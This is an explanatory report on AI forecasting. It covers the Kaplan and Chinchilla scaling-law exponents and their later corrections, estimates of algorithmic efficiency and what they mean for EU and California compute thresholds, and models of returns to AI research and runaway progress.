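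For one of its new estimates, the group kept the old model and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7x speed-up. The remaining simulations have a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring them also to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 makes the date later, since it implies that AI's contribution has been growing less steeply. The simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July and December 2027. The latest, mid-2028, assumes that the labour uplift reported by staff grows exponentially, which is close to the method the group had trusted most in August.

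## Scaling exponents from Kaplan to the corrected Chinchilla fit

A doubling time relates AI progress to the calendar. A scaling law relates it to resources instead. It is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how a model's error falls as they use more computing power, more data or a larger model. The simplest version is

L = E + k / C^γ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token in a text. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable, and k is a constant. The scaling exponent γ sets how fast the rest of the loss, called the reducible error, shrinks as compute grows. Using 100 times the compute cuts the reducible error by 90% if γ is 0.5, but by only 37% if γ is 0.1.

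Language models have small scaling exponents (γ), so small differences between estimates matter. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, which is 1,024 times if γ is 0.1 but 102 times if it is 0.15. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law describes the data locally and may not hold in other regimes.

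### Larger models or more text

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws concerns a second exponent, which describes how the best model size grows with compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs roughly

C = 6 × N × D

With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model can afford only half as much text.

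Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) recommended using most of any increase in training compute to make the model larger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. When they varied size and data separately, the loss fell slightly faster with data, which seems to favor adding data instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference by noting that larger models learn more from each token. This result partly explains the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, most of which trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

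Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that size and data should grow equally, each as roughly C^0.5. The team trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent for size in three ways. Training each model size for several lengths of time and picking the best model at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the best size for each gave 0.49. Fitting one formula to all the final losses gave 0.46.

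For a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponents imply a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times the data. With an exponent of 0.5, model size and data each grow about 32-fold.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training a model called Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, a difference that a forecast based only on training compute would have missed. Chinchilla also passed 63.4%, the best score that competitive forecasters had on average predicted for June 2023, more than a year early.

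### Where the 0.73 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, suited to about 130 billion tokens, for every run, and Hoffmann's team argued that this made shorter runs look worse than they should.

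Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's method and changing one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
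| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay and tune the other training settings to each model's size | 0.50 |

(The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected it for the effect of training on too much text per step.)

The last layer converts a model's internal results into a prediction of the next token. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best run for some small models, so these models needed extra data to get past it. Both mistakes affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right exponent but misidentified the cause of the disagreement. Matching the decay to each run, as their explanation suggested,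 moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches 0.50 with no decay at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely from published numbers. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the model can process. In Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters but add only 5% to one with a billion. Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Chinchilla's formula and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

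The two papers differ on how much the warm-up and other settings contributed, partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted figure. They agree that the counting was a major cause and learning-rate decay was not.

The effect of a parameter-counting error on the exponents depends on its type as well as its size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) altered the parameter counts of Chinchilla's models and refitted the formula. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant of up to 40 million parameters gave model-size exponents ranging from 0.20 to 0.48. Like leaving out the embeddings, this changes a small model's count by a large percentage and a large model's by almost nothing.

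### The mistake in Chinchilla's third method

The formula in Hoffmann's third method splits the reducible error into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. A and B scale the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N or D grows.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, where each point's position gave the model's size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that fitted badly. The original values below are the unrounded ones they found in the source files of Hoffmann's paper.

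| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit was inconsistent with Chinchilla itself, which Hoffmann's team had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their other two methods. The discrepancy disappears in the refit, which uses the same formula and fitting procedure. This counts against the team's plausible explanation that the third method favoured smaller models because the data bent slightly and the fitting procedure gave less weight to small runs.

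Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave a suspiciously narrow 80% interval for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such an interval would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

A Chinchilla lead author later explained that the team's program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had repeated the fit on random samples of the data. The program stopped early on those too, close to its starting values, so every sample gave nearly the same answer. As with AISI's test of leaving out one model at a time, agreement between the repeated fits could not reveal an error they all shared.

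The paper's main text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted error from limited data by 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

### What it takes to halve the error

The formula also shows how fast the loss falls with compute if the developer always chooses the best model size. Replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. This gives

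αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best size, then, a 1% increase in the model would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in the data. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting these back into the formula, both parts of the error shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

So γ = αβ/(α+β), which is 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the refit, as Pearce and Song also report. Halving the reducible error therefore takes 88 times the compute under the original fit and 49 times under the refit. If training compute grew fourfold every year and nothing else changed, the halving would take 39 months under the original fit and 34 months under the refit.

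Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent for loss, 0.050, applies to the whole loss because their formula has no floor. It seems far more pessimistic than exponents for the reducible part of the loss, but the two aren't directly comparable. Halving the whole loss at that rate would take about a million times the compute. Pearce and Song fitted a formula without a floor to simulated Chinchilla data, again with small models and no embeddings, and got 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that they attribute to Kaplan's study.

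Reaching a low loss can take more compute on the refit than on the original Chinchilla fit, even though the refit's exponent is higher, because its floor is also higher, which leaves less loss to remove. At Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit 1.97. Getting down to 1.85 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute on the original fit and about 6,400 times on the refit. The refit's figure is very uncertain, because 1.85 is only 0.03 above the refit's floor, which has a standard error of 0.03. Still, a forecaster who updates the exponent but keeps the old floor can get the direction of the change wrong.

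### Why an average would have been wrong

In 2022 a cautious planner might have averaged 0.73 and 0.50 and used 0.615. Suppose a developer starts with the best model for its budget, then gets a thousand times the compute and divides it between model size and training data according to one of these exponents. The last column, calculated from the refitted formula, shows how many times as much compute the developer would need to match the loss from the best division.

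| Exponent for model size | Model | Data | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Kaplan) | 155x | 6.5x | 2.2x |
| 0.615 (average) | 70x | 14x | 1.2x |
| 0.50 (Hoffmann) | 32x | 32x | 1.0x |

Hoffmann and colleagues had already tested Chinchilla against Gopher, and by 2024 two groups had traced Kaplan's exponent to specific mistakes. Giving that exponent any weight after that wastes compute. Averaging the two exponents would have been reasonable for someone who had no way to find out which team was right, because the average wastes much less compute than Kaplan's exponent does.

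Averaging works when each estimate misses the true value at random, because the errors tend to cancel. Kaplan's error was systematic, so repeating the study would have reproduced it. Pearce and Song list seven later studies that left out embeddings, as Kaplan did, and three that counted all parameters. An average of many published exponents could therefore have been less accurate than an average of two.

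Some disagreement about the exponent remains. DeepSeek got 0.578 on one of the datasets that Porian and colleagues used, and attributed this value to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same data and suspects that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once. Differences of this size might well reflect real differences in data, in which case a developer should use the exponent for the data it has.

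### How much the corrected fit can support

Finding the mistakes did much more to settle how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data than how far the loss will fall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the standard formula for any of its 50 models, with errors of up to 15.2%. Correcting the counts still gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers also lose little if their split is slightly off, since even using the averaged exponent takes only 20% more compute.

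Forecasts of the loss are more sensitive to which runs are included in the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs. Including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, and halving the reducible error then takes 35 times the compute instead of 49, though the best division of the budget hardly changes.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined the problem more generally, using four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They fitted the usual formula in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve implied that reaching the same loss would need 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one did. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a difference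 of 23 to 43 months.

Part of this spread comes from poor fitting, because the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Even a better procedure does not always remove the spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best fit that still differed by a factor of 75. These are the extremes, and a forecaster may have good reason to think a curve between them is more likely. But the range is so much wider than the gap between 88 and 49 that a single exponent, even a corrected one, is a poor basis for predicting loss far beyond the data.

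The shape of the formula is another source of doubt. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula, which adds the two errors, with one that links them more closely, as Kaplan's did. On one collection of runs, the two formulas made almost equally large errors when predicting far beyond the data. When *Skaling* fitted both to a smaller selection of the same runs, the error from Chinchilla's formula was about six times larger. A forecaster with few runs therefore has the most reason to try more than one formula.

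### From loss to a capability threshold

All of these exponents describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The formula has no term for the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, or for the compute a model uses while working on a task. It also leaves out the cost of running the finished model. Porian and colleagues note that including that cost favours a smaller model than Chinchilla's rule does.

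Lyptus Research's hacking tests give a rough idea of how much the compute used during a task can matter. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its time horizon. If the relationship is a power law, the horizon grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.76, but two measurements of one model aren't enough to show that it is. The 0.76 also isn't comparable with the 0.178 for pretraining, because the 0.76 describes hours of human work and the 0.178 describes error. Still, no law for pretraining loss would have predicted the longer horizon, because it came from giving the same trained model more tokens.

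Even within pretraining, an exponent for loss is not enough to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. A planner would also need to know the loss at which the ability appears, which the formula doesn't give. Porian and colleagues call predicting abilities from small models an important open problem, since most of the abilities in question don't appear in models as small as theirs.

A better model can still do worse in some subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. After the switch to Chinchilla, a threshold that depended on formal logic would have seemed further away, even though the average over all subjects would have shown rapid progress.

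For a threshold in hours of work, measuring how the time horizon changes with training compute is more useful, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did for their forecast of a compute slowdown. Their evidence is limited, but using it does not require guessing which loss corresponds to a month of work.

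## Algorithmic efficiency and legal compute thresholds

A scaling law describes one way of training a model, but developers keep finding better methods and data. Each year, they can therefore reach the same performance with less training compute. Published central values for this yearly saving, called algorithmic efficiency, range from about 2x to 60x.

This number matters to lawmakers because some of them use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and guard it against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies from 10^26 FLOP. Neither threshold falls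 when training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and 10^24 in two years, a developer could then build it with compute well below both thresholds.

### From 3x to 60x a year

The 3x figure is the oldest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted text, mostly from Wikipedia. They took Chinchilla's formula for the loss and replaced model size N and data D with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar, even if a developer changes neither:

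N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are rates of progress fitted to the data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. The estimated doubling time for effective compute is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals growth of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The estimate's weakness is that training runs grew while methods improved, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

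Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the score, F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can hold C constant while ln F falls by Δb/k, so

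annual gain = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k required families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 6x a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20 and yields 4x, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and yields 20x. With a lower k, the calculation attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software. Across the three families, the range is 1x to 50x when statistical error is included. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

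The 60x figure comes from a more direct method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers only 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the post lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fits a line through them.

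The estimated fall in the compute needed to reach a given level ranges from a factor of 2 a year at the 50-point level to a factor of 30,000 at the 45-point level, with a median of 16. The 60x figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that the author chose subjectively, and the 45-point level pulls it up. The trend line for that level begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less estimated compute, a difference implausibly large for a week of progress across the field. Without Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model, the weighted average drops to 44x and the median stays at 16x, so the median is the safer figure. Even that may be too high, because a method that looks for the model that used the least compute at each level will tend to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

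The full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives the author's expectation as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A critic in the comments objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress, and when asked for a number on the post's measure for the year to September 2026, gave a forecast that worked out to about 13x.

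### Which of these a lawmaker needs

The estimates measure different things. The 3x figure describes pretraining and text prediction over a decade. The 6x figure describes how much software contributed among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled (trained on the output of a larger model). The 16x and 60x figures describe catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, by any means.

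Catch-up ought to be faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the finished model. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a compute threshold, since the regulator wants to know how soon a capability first seen in a very large model will appear in one below the threshold. A lawmaker who uses 3x because it is the best-known figure is using an estimate of something other than catch-up.

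The 3x estimate also has less support than it appears to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists it alongside a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a third estimate of about 3x. But the third estimate comes from the falling price of running models, so its agreement with a figure for training compute may be a coincidence.

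In Epoch AI's post, one of the researchers behind both the 3x and 6x estimates gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates apply a single efficiency multiplier to small and large models alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, undid its modern features one by one, and measured how much extra compute each change required. Most features had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the features and the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

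They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352x efficiency gain from switching to Transformers and another 3.7x from moving from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's. With smaller changes included, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, whereas the 2024 study's rate implies 22,000x. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as little as 20x.

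This is a long extrapolation because, as Epoch AI notes, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep building larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network handles each token. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, a growth rate of zero.

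For a threshold adopted in the 2020s, the sensible baseline is a Transformer. That baseline excludes most of the 3,360x efficiency gain, because the improvements other than the switch from LSTMs total only about tenfold. If no other factors were at work, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall towards the legal threshold quite slowly.

But the experiments did not cover better data or the training that follows pretraining, and Epoch AI's author suspects that data account for much of the gain. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10x a year, the newer model would be a million times more efficient, yet their designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made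 the models more expensive to run. That shift alone could reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

Another possible explanation for the result, offered in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that companies developed algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, a law that makes it cheaper to stay small would give them a reason to look for gains at small scale instead. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that smaller developers would catch up much more slowly if leading companies kept their improvements secret, though they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

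### How long a capability stays above the line

The choice of rate translates directly into time. For a tenfold fall in required compute,

years = ln 10 / ln(annual gain)

| Annual gain | Source | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
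| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The third column also shows how long it takes for a capability that first appears in a 10^26 FLOP model to become achievable below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x per year, anyone who builds a model with that capability will have to notify regulators for about two years. At 60x per year, that period shrinks to about seven months.

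The lower rows become less reliable toward the right of the table. A 60x annual rate sustained for two years means a 3,600-fold saving, but MIRI's data cover little more than two years, and some of the lines are fitted to models released within a few months of each other. The 2024 study gives a similar warning about its own rate, noting that its data include no directly observed gain as large as 10,000x, let alone 22,000x. For a period of about a year, a range of 3x to 20x a year covers most of the central values. At those rates, the tenfold fall would take between nine months and two years.

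### How many models will cross it

Growth in compute puts more and more models above a fixed compute threshold, even as efficiency gains let capable models stay below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

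Kumar and Manning use 4.1x a year as their central value for the growth of total compute, a compromise between two estimates. Training compute in their historical data had grown by 6.3x a year, while a 2024 forecast by Dean, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI, gave 3.4x. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other and said the weighting was subjective. The choice matters because, over the four years to the end of 2028, total compute would grow 134-fold at 3.4x a year and nearly 1,600-fold at 6.3x.

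These are their cumulative counts at the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The second row uses a compute threshold of 10^26 because of a federal export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind. California's law uses the same threshold, so the row also gives a rough estimate of how many models that law will cover.

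Epoch AI had counted 24 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, almost exactly the 23 that Kumar and Manning's model produces. But they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand to match the data, which makes the check easier to pass. Their intervals also contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this test is weaker than they suggest because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The early evidence from 2025 is more useful. The count had reached about 30 by mid-April, and at that rate it would reach about 45 by December, which is the median forecast. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. This is too vague to confirm the median forecast of 32 new models for 2026, but it suggests the forecast was not wildly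 high.

The model count could overstate the number of regulated models, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and it is unclear whether image and video generators fall under the rules. It could also understate the number, because the database includes only notable models and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

### Two problems that pull the line in opposite directions

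The forecast has no term for algorithmic efficiency and needs none, because it counts FLOP, not capabilities. The median count above 10^25 is 77 at the end of 2026, and the median count above 10^26 is 81 two years later. A regulator would therefore have to raise the threshold about tenfold every two years to keep its workload steady, but lower it tenfold in about the same time to keep catching the same capability. The second figure assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the slowest of the three headline rates.

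Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a small agency could plan for. But capabilities fall below a moving threshold faster than a fixed one. If the largest training run grows 4x a year and efficiency improves 3x, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a given capability grows 12x a year. A capability that started at the threshold would need only a tenth of the threshold compute after 11 months, compared with 25 months under a fixed threshold.

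Such a rule makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of others, for example because nobody has yet built defences against what the newest models can do. It makes much less sense for a capability such as help with biological weapons, which stays just as harmful after it becomes cheap to obtain.

### A first filter that can be updated

Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that compute correlates with capability and that developers can measure it before they finish a model. A threshold only needs to identify the models worth a closer look, and officials can change it when it becomes outdated. Kumar and Manning approvingly quote the description of a threshold as an "initial filter".

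The reply works well for the growing number of models above the threshold. If 165 models cross it and most are harmless, officials can review them briefly and apply lighter duties. The reply works less well for efficiency gains, because a model below the threshold won't be reviewed unless something other than compute triggers it. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are comparable, but someone has to notice the model first.

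The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. An internal Commission note then listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The package of amendments that took effect in July did not change the timetable for the largest models' duties,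 according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

A little over eight months passed between the first of those reports and the April one. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of 2.1 at 3x a year, and by a factor of 17 at 60x. A power to update the threshold is enough at 3x a year if officials use it every year or two, but at 60x the threshold would be out of date before a normal consultation had closed.

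The change France and Germany asked for would also help with only one of the two problems. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the median forecast for the end of 2026 from 77 models to 24. But any capability that now takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP would immediately fall below the threshold, whereas with algorithmic efficiency improving 3x a year, it would have stayed above the old one for another 18 months. Covering models with that capability by other means depends on the Act's criteria for systemic risk, and the same internal note listed work on those criteria among the things to postpone.

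## Returns to AI research and the prospect of runaway progress

The efficiency gains in the previous section came mostly from human researchers, who devised and tested better ways to train models. AI systems now do some of this work. If they did all of it, every improvement in AI software would also improve the workforce looking for the next one. Whether this process speeds up or dies down depends on a ratio called r, the returns to research. Changing a parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasts usually moves a predicted date, but lowering r from 1.1 to 0.9 removes the date altogether.

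The usual model comes from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, so doubling E multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When A doubles and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, each time research effort doubles.

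Suppose AI does all the research, and effort rises in proportion to software quality because better software lets the same chips do more research. Replacing E with A (times a constant) makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each doubling of quality raises the growth rate, so the next comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless developers keep adding chips or people. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential.

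### What an excess of 0.39 implies

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Both exponents are central estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, and Li's team uses them "for illustration only".

Software quality in the example starts out doubling every 4.5 months, a growth rate g of ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 a month. Solving the equation gives a curve that reaches infinity after

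time = 1 / ((λ − β) × g) = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

The answer depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is much smaller than either of them. The table shows how many times better the software gets, with β fixed at 1.01 and the starting growth rate at 0.154.

| λ − β | r | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 3.1x | 26x | – | 16.65 months |
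| 0.195 | 1.19 | 2.8x | 9.9x | – | 33.3 months |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.5x | 6.3x | 256x | never |
| −0.195 | 0.81 | 2.3x | 4.8x | 43x | never |
| −0.39 | 0.61 | 2.2x | 4.0x | 19x | never |

Halving the excess doubles the time until progress becomes infinite, and with a negative excess it never does. If λ were 0.2 lower and β 0.2 higher, errors of 14% and 20%, progress would never become infinite, rather than doing so in 16.65 months. Yet after six months the middle three rows are still close together, at 2.3x to 2.8x, so early progress would give little indication of which row was correct.

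The phrase "doubling every 4.5 months" is ambiguous when growth accelerates. In the calculation above, it describes the initial growth rate, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If it means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months, and under a third reading it does so after 11.54 months.

Chan and colleagues take their model to break down at the point where software quality becomes infinite. Li and colleagues show that quality never becomes infinite if every improvement needs some fixed time, however short, before it helps with research. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A planner should therefore ask when AI will reach some finite level.

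In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The fit could not guarantee that the exponent would stay the same for another 66 years.

The value of r also affects what a policy can achieve. Suppose a government required AI companies to use half of their automated researchers for safety work. In the example, this would delay the infinity from 16.65 to 44 months, a factor of 2^1.4. To prevent the infinity entirely, the diverted share would have to keep rising, to 47% when software is ten times better than today's and 85% when it is a thousand times better. If r is below 1, there is no infinity even if every automated researcher works on capabilities.

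### Estimating r

When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that the difficulties of measuring these returns can make the results "highly uncertain or unreliable". For AI, outsiders don't know either growth rate well.

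*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, uses rounded figures of 3x a year for both software and effort, which puts r exactly on the borderline, at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The software figure is the 2024 estimate of algorithmic efficiency from text prediction. The effort figure is a compromise between the growth in staff at leading companies, which was 2x to 3x a year, and the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which was about 3.3x.

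Other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite give values of r well below and well above this. If efficiency improves 2.5x a year and effort grows 3.3x, r is 0.77. If efficiency improves 10x and effort grows only 2x, r is 3.3. These pairings are extreme, but they show that all the disagreement over algorithmic efficiency carries over to r. The data also cover different periods, since the 3x for software covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures begin in 2022.

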